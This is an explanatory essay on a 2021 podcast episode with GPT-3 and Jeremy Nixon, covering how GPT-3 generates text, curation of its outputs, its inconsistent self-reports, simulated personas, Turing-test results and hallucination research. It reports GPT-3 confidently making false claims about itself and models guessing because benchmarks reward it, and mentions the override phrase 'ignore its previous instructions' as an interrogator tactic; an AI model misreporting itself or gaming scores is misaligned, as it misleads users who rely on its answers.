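# "An interview with an A.I.": the 2021 Clearer Thinking episode with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon

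## How the episode was made and how GPT-3 wrote its lines

*An interview with an A.I. (with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon)* is a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. It contains staged conversations with GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, and an interview in which the researcher Jeremy Nixon explains the model. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia and presented it in 2020, before ChatGPT made such programs widely known. The podcast's site dates the episode, number 73 in a weekly series, 1 October 2021, but podcast feeds list it under 30 September.

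Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, conducts the interview. Its producer, Josh Castle, introduces the segments and reads most of GPT-3's lines aloud, since the model produced only text. Nixon had been a guest once before, in May 2021. Clearer Thinking's *Knowledge Management and Deugenesis (with Jeremy Nixon)* (2021) introduces him as the founder of Consilience, an information retrieval company, who had earlier done machine learning research at Google Brain and studied applied mathematics at Harvard. He also co-founded AGI House, a community of AI developers in Silicon Valley, according to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*.

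The episode opens with Greenberg interviewing GPT-3 about intelligence, free will, death and self-improvement. Nixon's interview comes next. Greenberg then talks to GPT-3 again, first asking it to answer as the philosopher Peter Singer. Partway through, a sound effect plays, and Castle reveals afterwards that from that point on GPT-3 wrote Greenberg's lines as well as its own. The fourth segment is by a blogger whom the transcript calls LSUser, who had GPT-3 write the part of Elon Musk and then told the character that he was a simulation. The last segment is a scene between Donald Trump and Kanye West, written entirely by GPT-3 and read by two of Amazon's synthetic voices. The producers chose them because they had met on record during Trump's presidency and because anyone would recognise their personalities.

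### From prompt to reply

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that GPT-3 reads and predicts. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, puts a token at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through 96 layers of calculation to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

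The program then picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose the text so far ends in "I would like to discuss" and only three tokens are possible: "death" at 50%, "music" at 30% and "money" at 20% (the numbers are invented). The program draws one of them with those chances, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text to get the next token, so a reply of forty tokens takes forty rounds.

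The user can adjust the chances of each word with a setting called temperature. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for this kind of request, gives its range as 0 to 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the chances as they are. In the example, the chance of "death" rises to about 66% at 0.5 and falls to about 42% at 2. Second tries are worth making only because GPT-3 picks its words partly at random. Greenberg never gives the temperature he used, so we can't tell how much his second tries tended to differ from his first ones.

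GPT-3's reply ends when it reaches a length limit or a piece of text that the user has set as a stopping point. Greenberg then types his next line, and the conversation so far becomes the prompt, the text that the model continues. GPT-3's parameters, the numbers that OpenAI adjusted in training and that determine the output, don't change during the interview, so any continuity comes from the transcript in the prompt.

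*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the limit on how much text the model can process at once as 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The first interview is much longer than that, and Greenberg says that he made it in a few large pieces and stitched them together. The procedure also doesn't restrict the model to one speaker. If nobody stops it, GPT-3 will continue an interview transcript by writing the host's next question as well, and the trick with the sound effect required only this.

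### Nixon's explanation, checked against the papers

Nixon describes a neural network as a series of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step after each one. For people who remember some statistics, Greenberg describes it as repeated linear regression with a nonlinearity in between. Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. With it, Nixon says, each layer can work on interactions between the features that the previous layer found. In image networks, the early layers pick out edges and curves and the later ones pick out something closer to whole objects, but Nixon knew of no equally clear pattern for text.

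Training means adjusting the network's matrices until its predictions improve, which requires examples labeled with the right answer. People used to write those labels by hand. GPT-3's training is self-supervised, meaning that the labels come from the data itself. The network predicts the next word in a text, and the word that actually follows is the label. Every sentence on the web can therefore serve as a training example without hand labeling. Greenberg and Nixon agree that this narrow task teaches the network so much because text contains poems, translations, arithmetic and arguments, and a program that predicts all of it well has to learn something about each.

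Nixon's account is fair up to this point, but he is less exact about the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Older recurrent networks read a sentence in order, and the network's state at the fifth word depends on its state at the fourth. This is slow, as Nixon says, and it wastes chips that are good at doing thousands of calculations at once. A transformer handles all positions together. Nixon is wrong that transformers were the first models of their kind to do this. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, names earlier systems that computed all positions in parallel, including ByteNet and ConvS2S. It presents the transformer as the first model of this kind to rely entirely on self-attention. The advantage over the earlier systems is that any two positions can exchange information in a fixed number of steps,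 however far apart they are.

Attention works like this. For each position the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others by multiplying them together, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key:

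Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Nixon says that the transformer averages a sentence into a vector whose size does not depend on the sentence's length. He is probably referring to an averaging step that the network does perform, but it does so separately for each position and never combines the sentence into a single vector. A sentence of twenty tokens enters a layer of GPT-3 as twenty vectors and leaves as twenty vectors, each 12,288 numbers long.

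Nixon also does not explain that GPT-3 can process tokens in "parallel" only when they already exist. During training the whole text is available, so the network can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in the same pass, while a mask hides later tokens from each position. GPT-3 can also read Greenberg's question in one pass, but the tokens of its answer do not exist yet, so it has to write them one at a time, as a recurrent network would.

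Few-shot learning means getting a model to do a task by putting examples in the prompt, with no further training. Nixon describes giving the model one to five examples and then expecting it to do as well as a system trained on a great many. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100. The number of examples affected the results. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several, so a single example made it worse. Whether it matched specially trained systems also depended on the test. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 71.2%, against 68.0% for the best trained system Brown and colleagues list, but on Natural Questions, a set of more fine-grained questions, it scored 29.9% against 44.5%.

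It was unclear what happens inside the model when it sees examples. Greenberg suggests that the examples steer it to a part of the network that had already learned the task. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or recognises something from its training, though one of their experiments provides some evidence of new learning. They put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It got 8% right without examples and 67% with them, and the training text is unlikely to contain such an artificial task.

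Nixon is right in his main point, that GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in scale and involved no new concept. GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many, on nearly the same architecture. The one change that Brown and colleagues mention is a sparser pattern of attention in some layers. Nixon talks almost only about parameters here, but the data also grew, from 40 gigabytes of text to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers. GPT-2 had little of GPT-3's few-shot ability, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also notes.

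Nixon then gives two examples of what scale suddenly made possible, and the second holds up better than the first. The first is multiplying numbers with several digits. GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, which is much better than nothing, but most people wouldn't call it being able to multiply. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums. The second example, fooling human readers, is solid. Brown and colleagues showed around 80 Americans short news articles, some real and some by GPT-3, and the participants told them apart 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a deliberately bad model, the figure was 86%. A program picked the articles, so researchers couldn't select the best ones. "Suddenly" is a bit strong even for this example, since a model with a thirteenth of the parameters had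 already brought readers down to 55%.

### The prompt

Greenberg reads his prompt aloud before the first interview, whereas most people who published GPT-3 dialogues did not share theirs. The prompt says that the host of Clearer Thinking is interviewing GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on hundreds of billions of words. That figure is about right, since the training run covered 300 billion tokens. The prompt presents the episode as the first long-form podcast interview with an artificial intelligence, and describes GPT-3 as "amazingly intelligent", with thoughtful and insightful answers and "a tremendous amount of wisdom". It ends with Greenberg's opening line and a label for the next speaker, "the extremely advanced artificial intelligence GPT-3", followed by a colon, and GPT-3 continued the text from there.

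Greenberg says openly that he was steering GPT-3, and he had a good reason. A model that imitates text of every quality will follow a dull opening with more dull text, and describing the guest as brilliant makes brilliant lines more likely. The same description also makes the guest more likely to boast of being brilliant. When the guest insists a few lines into the interview that it is intelligent, GPT-3 is continuing a text that has just described the guest that way.

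### Two tries or six

A known problem with impressive GPT-3 dialogues, which Greenberg raises himself, is that the audience does not know how many attempts went into each line. Someone may have generated fifty versions and kept the best. To limit this kind of curation, Greenberg allowed GPT-3 at most two outputs per reply and required himself to use one of them.

Greenberg says that once or twice he broke his rule by accidentally refreshing again, which gave him three outputs to choose from. He also threw out one section that did not work and redid it with a different prompt. He says he usually kept the first output, though "quite often" he went for a second. Castle later says the rule allowed up to two additional responses, or three in all. Greenberg's account deserves more trust because he made the choices.

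The other segments followed looser rules. LSUser generated an average of about five additional outputs per reply, and Castle tells listeners that this improved the Musk dialogue. In the Trump and West scene, the producers sometimes rejected GPT-3's first suggestion because it was repetitive, nonsensical or too boring.

To see how much difference two or six tries can make, suppose that half of all outputs are acceptable and that each try is independent of the others. Both assumptions are invented to make the calculation possible. The chance that at least one of n tries is acceptable is then 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the chance of twenty acceptable replies in a row is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)²⁰.

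| Outputs per reply | Chance of an acceptable reply | Bad replies to expect in twenty | Chance of twenty good ones in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 75% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 2.5 | 7% |
| 6 | 98% | 0.3 | 73% |

GPT-3 comes across as an erratic guest under Greenberg's rule and a fluent one under LSUser's, even though its hit rate is the same. A listener who hears both segments but misses Castle's remark would conclude that GPT-3 is much better at playing Musk than at playing itself.

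The gap depends on the share of outputs that are acceptable. If nine in ten were, two tries per reply would already give an 82% chance of twenty acceptable replies in a row, and further tries would add less. The assumption that replies are independent is shakier, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. A bad reply tends to lead to more bad ones, so removing it early protects the replies that follow. I suspect the table understates how much curation helps a long conversation, but I can't check this because nobody in the episode published the rejected outputs, if they kept them at all.

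A reader of another GPT-3 dialogue, posted on a web forum, proposed a way to measure curation without judging which outputs are acceptable. Everything the model might write next is split into two equally probable halves, and choosing a half counts as one bit if a person does it and zero if a coin flip does. The total measures how far the published text has moved from what the model would have written alone (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). Picking one output from n adds at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for one of two and 2.6 for one of six. Over twenty replies, that comes to at most 20 bits for Greenberg, equivalent to picking one conversation from about a million, and at most about 52 bits for LSUser, equivalent to picking one from nearly four quadrillion.

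Greenberg's real figure must be lower than 20, given how often he kept the first output. However, the count doesn't include the section he redid or the writing of the prompt, which can change the whole character of the replies before anyone selects among them.

### The presence penalty

During the first interview, GPT-3 starts repeating the same answer. Greenberg tells it that it may be in a loop and that he has raised its "presence penalty" to 0.06 to get it out.

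The presence penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. OpenAI gives the formula in the current version of its guide. Before the draw, the program changes the score of each token:

new score = old score − c × (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c is greater than 0)

Here c is the number of times the token has already appeared. The frequency penalty grows with each repetition, while the presence penalty stays the same after the first appearance.

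Softmax uses powers of e, so subtracting 0.06 from a token's score multiplies its odds against the unpenalised tokens by e to the power of −0.06, or 0.94, which is a cut of 6%. If a model in a loop is about to repeat a sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, it has a 35% chance of repeating the whole sentence. A penalty of 0.06 on each of those tokens and none on the alternatives lowers that chance to 33%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

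OpenAI calls values of about 0.1 to 1 reasonable for reducing repetition somewhat, so 0.06 is below that range. Even the cautious advice in *Difference between frequency and presence penalties?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, is to raise the penalty by 0.1 at a time. Perhaps the transcript got the number wrong. It has many other errors, including giving the model's name as GBT, GPD and PPT. If Greenberg set the penalty to 0.6, which would be a sensible value to try, the odds fall by 45%, and the chance of the repeated sentence goes from 35% to 16%.

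It is also unclear whether the penalty could have affected this loop. According to the guide, the penalty is based on tokens the model has "sampled", but according to OpenAI's reference page, it is based on the text so far. GPT-3's earlier answers were part of the prompt by then. If "sampled" covers only the current reply, those answers would not count, and the penalty would only discourage repetition within that reply. Both pages describe the current service, which may have worked differently in 2021.

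The loop ended after Greenberg announced the new setting, but he had also asked GPT-3 at the same time whether it minded his changing its parameters. A new question is about the most reliable way to get a new answer from a program that continues text, so the question may have ended the loop, rather than the setting.

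## What GPT-3's answers show

A few lines into the first interview, GPT-3 tells Greenberg that it is intelligent. He answers that claiming to be intelligent is not the same as being intelligent, and that some people will say GPT-3 only produces these words because they are likely to follow his. If those people are right, nothing GPT-3 says about itself is evidence, because a different prompt would have led to a different claim.

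Greenberg's scepticism seems to conflict with his and Nixon's shared view that a network learns a good deal about the subject of a text by predicting the text. Nixon adds that the people who wrote the text had some clear model of how their concepts fit together, and that the network has to pick up those patterns to reproduce their writing.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. "It only predicts the next token" describes the task OpenAI set, but not how the network performs it. A program that correctly predicts the next token after "Four of us split the bill of 84 dollars, so each of us paid", and after thousands of similar sentences with other numbers, has to be able to divide.

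For GPT-3's remarks about itself, though, Nixon's argument supports the sceptics. Sentences in the training text that begin with "I think" or "I decided" are almost always by people and about people, so a model that learns to predict them learns how people describe their minds. None of the text described what goes on inside GPT-3, because GPT-3 did not exist yet. There is therefore some reason to think GPT-3 learned about chairs or Kant from the text, but much less reason to think it learned about itself.

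### Can a program learn meaning from text alone?

Nixon says this kind of research frustrates many linguists, as well as cognitive scientists such as Douglas Hofstadter. According to him, they think a statistical model of associations between words should not be able to truly understand them. He doesn't give their reasons, but the philosopher David Chalmers offers one in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Chalmers's objection is that GPT-3 never connects its words to perception and action. It can learn that "anger" turns up near "shouting" without ever having heard anyone shout. This objection fits GPT-3 better than some of its successors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that GPT-4V, for example, takes images as well as text.

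The same work recounts an older objection, that good answers don't prove understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had written down the best reply to anything a judge might ask. It would converse very well just by looking up its answers. GPT-3 can't work like this, because the list would be too long. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 10²⁰ possible texts of twenty tokens, more than half a billion for each of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-3 has to work out most of its replies from something far more compact, though doing so doesn't by itself amount to understanding.

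As a simpler check, Greenberg searches Google for GPT-3's definition of intelligence and doesn't find the wording anywhere. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) uses the same check on conversations with later models, and argues that if their more striking phrases are not their own, it is unclear whose they are. That is a reasonable question about authorship, but the check is weak evidence of understanding, because most long sentences have no exact match on Google and a slight paraphrase of someone else's idea would pass.

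Puzzles are a better test because the answer depends on a pattern rather than on familiar wording. Chalmers was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, which tested programs with questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" A program that just moves the last letter forward gives iijjkl. A program that treats each pair as a unit gives iijjll, which most people would prefer. Melanie Mitchell, a fellow student who had built a program called Copycat for these puzzles, later gave them to GPT-3. According to Chalmers, GPT-3 did a reasonable job, including the answer iijjll, though it was not as good as Copycat. Hofstadter's objection, as Nixon reports it, gives no reason to expect GPT-3 to do even that well.

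GPT-3 did less well on other tests. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tested the model with experiments designed for people. It solved some difficult problems posed as short stories, but its behaviour depended strongly on how the stories were presented, whereas a person who has understood a problem can usually cope with a change in its presentation. The model also failed a causal reasoning task altogether.

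One answer in the podcast is uneven in the same way. GPT-3 says that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and correctly multiplies these to get 100 trillion. It then adds another 100 trillion "connections", although synapses are the connections, and gives a total of a quadrillion, five times the sum of its own two numbers. This is hard to call either understanding or a lack of it. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes in Zimmermann and colleagues' collection that such questions need a more precise account of what understanding is. Until we have one, it is more useful to ask what GPT-3 can do and how easily a change in the question makes it fail.

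### How GPT-3 explains itself

GPT-3 defines intelligence as the ability to learn from experience and to choose behaviour that maximises one's chances of achieving one's goals. When Greenberg asks how it came up with this definition, GPT-3 says it took "an iterative approach", asking itself what it means to have a goal, then to learn, and finally to choose such behaviour.

Greenberg says he doesn't believe this, and he is right. GPT-3 wrote the definition immediately after his question, so it had no text in which to ask itself anything. Any deliberation would have had to happen inside the network while it was choosing tokens. GPT-3 might in principle have some access to that process, since it repeats its calculations on the earlier words whenever it processes the transcript again. But its training rewarded it for predicting what people write, not for describing its own calculations correctly.

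Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-3 took the steps from the definition, which was already in the prompt. The steps are the parts of that definition, and the last one repeats half of it word for word. GPT-3 could have written the same account if someone else had written the definition.

GPT-3's next reply contradicts this account. GPT-3 told Greenberg that someone who is asked what a chair is can simply give the definition, without first asking himself what it means to be a chair. In the previous reply, it had claimed to reach its own definition by asking itself this sort of question.

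Where the facts are known, GPT-3's other claims about itself tend to be wrong. It says that its training used a reading comprehension test with hundreds of thousands of sample sentences, and that its makers designed it to answer questions, but OpenAI trained it to predict ordinary text. It also recommends regular meditation, which it says it has "found to be helpful". GPT-3 has never meditated, but such claims are common in writing about self-improvement.

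GPT-3's denials are no more reliable than its boasts. When Greenberg explains embarrassment, GPT-3 replies that it doesn't know of any human emotions. He objects that its training text must have mentioned them millions of times. GPT-3 answers that he is incorrect, and then that it doesn't know what an emotion is. Later, it lists lacking the full range of human emotions as one way it is dumber than a human. Greenberg concludes that it is unfair to call GPT-3 a liar because it has no stable beliefs.

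A single word sometimes seems to set the direction of GPT-3's later answers. Greenberg asks whether GPT-3 minds if he asks a "meta point", and it says yes. A person might say this carelessly and mean "go ahead", but Greenberg takes it literally, so the transcript now contains a guest who objects to meta questions. GPT-3 continues in that character, saying that it minds them only from Greenberg because his are boring. Nothing suggests that it had this opinion before it wrote "yes".

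In the exchange about the meaning of life, GPT-3 gets stuck repeating an answer. It proposes death as a topic and links the meaning of life to the meaning of death. Asked what the meaning of death is, it answers that it doesn't know. Asked how the two are linked, it repeats that they are related, then answers that it doesn't know how. Once the transcript contains a few replies of "I don't know", another becomes a likely continuation. Greenberg warns that people will assume it is a dumb machine, and GPT-3 answers "42", the famous joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When he asks again, it goes back to answering that it doesn't know.

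GPT-3 also contradicts itself about how intelligent it is. During a debate, Greenberg tells it that it is clearly not as smart as a human, and it agrees. In the later interview, when it is called "a pretty impressive AI" and asked how it compares with people, it answers that it is more intelligent than most of them. Askell uses an invented example to describe the same effect of the prompt on the answer. GPT-3 calls itself Sarah and praises science if the text begins with Sarah, who likes science, but becomes Bob and agrees with him if it begins with Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

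The definition of intelligence GPT-3 gave Greenberg would have been a better guide. GPT-3 could pick up patterns from the text in front of it, but the interview made no lasting change to its network, and Chalmers sees no sign that it has goals beyond completing text. By that definition, its claim to be intelligent is weak. Chalmers is more generous, and grants it at least a weak form of intelligence if judged by its behaviour.

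### Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett

GPT-3's answers become longer and more fluent when Greenberg asks it to speak as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. It first objects that Kant's theory covers only obligations to other people, not to animals, which is a fair imitation of Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*. It then refers to "maxims that we're trying to maximize". In Kant, a maxim is the principle on which a person acts, so maximising one makes no sense. GPT-3 may have produced the phrase just because the two words are similar.

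The next mistake is more serious. A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences for well-being, but GPT-3, answering as Singer, says that we also need non-consequentialist reasons, and that these are why we try to help animals and people very far away. The real Singer is famous for arguing that we should prevent suffering in distant countries and in animals because it is just as bad there. Greenberg says he is confused, because he thought Singer cared only about consequences. GPT-3 replies that it is a utilitarian, then repeats that there are non-consequentialist reasons too.

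GPT-3 also gets the repugnant conclusion wrong. This is an objection, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, to the view that the best world is the one with the most total happiness. Ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 units of happiness each, have one trillion units in total. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, worth 1 unit each, have two trillion. The view therefore implies that the second population is better, which many people find repugnant.

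In GPT-3's version of the repugnant conclusion, the larger population has about the same average happiness as ours. That removes the problem, because the conclusion is repugnant only if the average falls a long way. GPT-3 then discusses hunger and how many people the Earth can support, which are irrelevant to a thought experiment about which world would be better. It tries to solve the problem by denying that the larger world is possible, but the same answer includes the claim that there are good reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion.

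Some answers are better. When asked about critics who say that he degrades severely mentally impaired humans by comparing them with animals, GPT-3's Singer calls for equal consideration of the interests of both, which is very close to the real Singer's argument. A listener who doesn't know Singer's work would have trouble telling this answer from the bad ones, because they all sound equally confident.

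Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without cherry-picking. For each question, 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

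The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and ordinary participants about 20%.

The experts picked Dennett's own answer about four times as often as the average machine imitation. They chose wrongly about half the time, but those choices were spread across four machine answers, or about 12% for each. The experts could tell the difference, but much less reliably than the researchers had expected.

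The Dennett model had two advantages over Greenberg's simulated Singer. It had extra training on Dennett's books, while the simulated Singer had only a short introduction in the prompt. Participants in the Dennett study also had to judge each answer without asking follow-up questions, whereas Greenberg exposed the contradiction about consequences by asking one.

### Musk, Trump and West

LSUser begins by asking his simulated Elon Musk why we probably live in a simulation. The reply, which starts from the video game Pong, closely follows what the real Musk said at a conference in 2016. LSUser then changes the colour of the character's sky to prove to him that he is a simulation himself. Musk never gave a speech about this, so GPT-3 has none to draw on. The character says he needs to lie down, then that he is going to be sick, and finally that he has a mind and feels things. LSUser replies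 that the character exists only as Mordor exists in *The Lord of the Rings* and has no moral significance.

Some readers on the web forum where LSUser posts his simulated conversations were uncomfortable with them. One thought the dialogue made LSUser look like a heartless villain, and compared him to journalists who photograph people in distress and then walk away. Another warned that anyone who leaves enough writing online can now expect strangers to simulate them. Someone then used GPT-3 to simulate that commenter, and its version of his comment contained only the text "[deleted]".

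Chalmers compares GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents, and suggests that it may be these agents, rather than GPT-3, that we should assess for consciousness. On this view, Musk, Singer and the guest called GPT-3 are all roles. Greenberg's prompt created the last of these by announcing a brilliant artificial intelligence. One of these characters says that he feels things and another says that it is not conscious, but the same network wrote both lines, so neither is good evidence about the network.

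But LSUser had no good evidence for his certainty either. Discounting what the character says leaves open whether GPT-3 is conscious. Chalmers is willing to consider that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious, and therefore that GPT-3 is too, though he expects that any such consciousness would be far simpler than ours. Askell points out that with animals we rely on behaviour and on the structure and evolution of their nervous systems, and asks what comparable evidence we could have for a machine. The forum readers have better reason to be uneasy about this uncertainty than about the character's distress, which GPT-3 would have written for any character in that scene.

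The producers had a different worry, that GPT-3 might only have been repeating Singer's and Musk's usual talking points in these segments. They added the Trump and West scene to see whether it could imitate a personality. The scene doesn't really settle this. Some of its best lines are borrowed, such as the one about "dragon energy", a phrase West used about himself and Trump in 2018. The scene also makes GPT-3 look better than it is, because its habit of repeating itself passes for Trump's way of talking. The best evidence of personality comes near the end, when West tells Trump that his biggest flaw is wanting so much to be liked. Trump asks whether West thinks he cares about that, and soon resorts to saying twice that he is the most powerful man in the world.

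### Who was asking the questions?

When Castle reveals the trick with the sound effect, he asks listeners whether they could tell the difference and invites them to write in.

The transcript doesn't mark the sound effect, but it contains some clues. Shortly after the two discuss swapping roles as a trick on the audience, Greenberg asks how GPT-3 will make him sound smarter than he is, then asks again in almost the same words. GPT-3 had repeated itself like this in the first interview. A little later, Greenberg has two turns in a row, which may be where two pieces of text were joined. His manner changes after that point. He had earlier told GPT-3 that it was beginning to "suck as a podcast guest", but now he calls it thoughtful and self-aware and asks whether it feels like a unique person.

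If the switch came before these lines, GPT-3 wrote both the compliment and the reply that it was more intelligent than most people. Greenberg's sceptical questions did much to make the first interview interesting, and without them the conversation turns into polite agreement.

The trick resembles a Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by text alone, but it was much easier for the machine because listeners had no reason to suspect the host and no real Greenberg to compare him with. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a stricter version with 126 students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person.

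| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

Chalmers had written that GPT-3 was closer to passing the Turing test than any earlier system, but not close. With the right prompt, GPT-4.5 later did better on the test than the real people it competed against. The prompt, which made a large difference, described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Greenberg's prompt was nearly the opposite because it asked for wisdom, which makes a system less likely to pass for an ordinary person.

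Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect from an AI. The most successful interrogators said something strange to see how the other side would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. Greenberg's listeners couldn't try either approach on him.

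## Whether generated text can be trusted, and how it can be misused

Greenberg could catch GPT-3's false statements about itself because he knew how OpenAI had trained it, but people who ask a program about something they don't know can't catch its errors this way. Greenberg tells Nixon that GPT-3 learned from large parts of the internet without learning which parts are true, so a user can't tell whether an answer reflects the scientific consensus or just what a lot of people online think.

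Nixon says one way around this is to use extractive answers, which are passages the program finds in an existing source and quotes instead of composing its own text. He says Google chose this method for its search results because readers can see which website or person made the claim and decide whether to trust them, much as they would ask a friend who is usually right about the subject.

An answer that the model composes itself has no author with a reputation. Nixon suggested making such answers safer by labelling the training text (scientific papers as probably true, Reddit posts as doubtful), creating a standard test for truthfulness, and having the model say how confident it is. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. He expected this to be a major focus of research for the next five years or so, until about 2026.

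An extracted quotation can be accurate and still make a false claim, so extraction mostly helps readers who already know the source. Many search tools now combine extraction and generation by having a model write an answer and attach links to it. Nixon partly anticipated this when he imagined a model that would compile ideas from four or five documents. Unlike a quotation, a generated summary may not match its source, and readers have to open the link to find out.

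### Learning falsehoods from people

A benchmark of the kind Nixon wanted appeared the month before the episode. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, and that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The researchers tested their first questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

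With the most favourable prompt, GPT-3 was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with access to the web. The researchers chose many of the questions to get wrong answers from GPT-3, so it would presumably have done better on ordinary ones. But they also counted "No comment" as truthful, which raises the score of a model that avoids the question. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

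The larger models were generally less truthful. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their superstitions. The larger models did better on questions with the same form but no myth behind them, so the myths were probably why they were less truthful.

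This is close to what Greenberg feared, and it supports Nixon's idea of using labels. Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate web text was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them bigger. Developers have since done a lot of this training, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says it has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in their output.

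### Why models guess

Labels can't prevent errors that a model makes without copying them from a website. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that wasn't in its training data.

The number of facts a model has seen only once is a good guide to how many it hasn't seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The researchers use this idea to prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained only to predict text will have an error rate on facts such as birthdays at least as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every training document is accurate.

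A model could still answer "I don't know". According to the researchers, models often guess instead because most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a birthday right, and a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, of which nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to produce models that guess.

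The remedy they propose is to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the birthday guess has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8.

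The choice of scoring can change how two models compare. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false answers to 58.7% and hardly ever declined. The models tie if only correct answers count, but if a point is subtracted for each false answer, Llama scores 8.8 per hundred questions and Gemma scores −19.9.

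GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, declined to answer about half the questions in the same test, which makes them safer but not much use to someone who needs an answer. Developers have released newer models since, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the best models now make mistakes.

Three of the four researchers who made the argument about benchmarks worked at OpenAI, and the argument suits a developer because it puts much of the blame on the people who write the tests. It explains why caution puts a company at a disadvantage, but no benchmark forces a company to train its models to guess. OpenAI's own GPT-5-Mini refuses many questions, which suggests that a developer can produce a cautious model while the benchmarks stay as they are.

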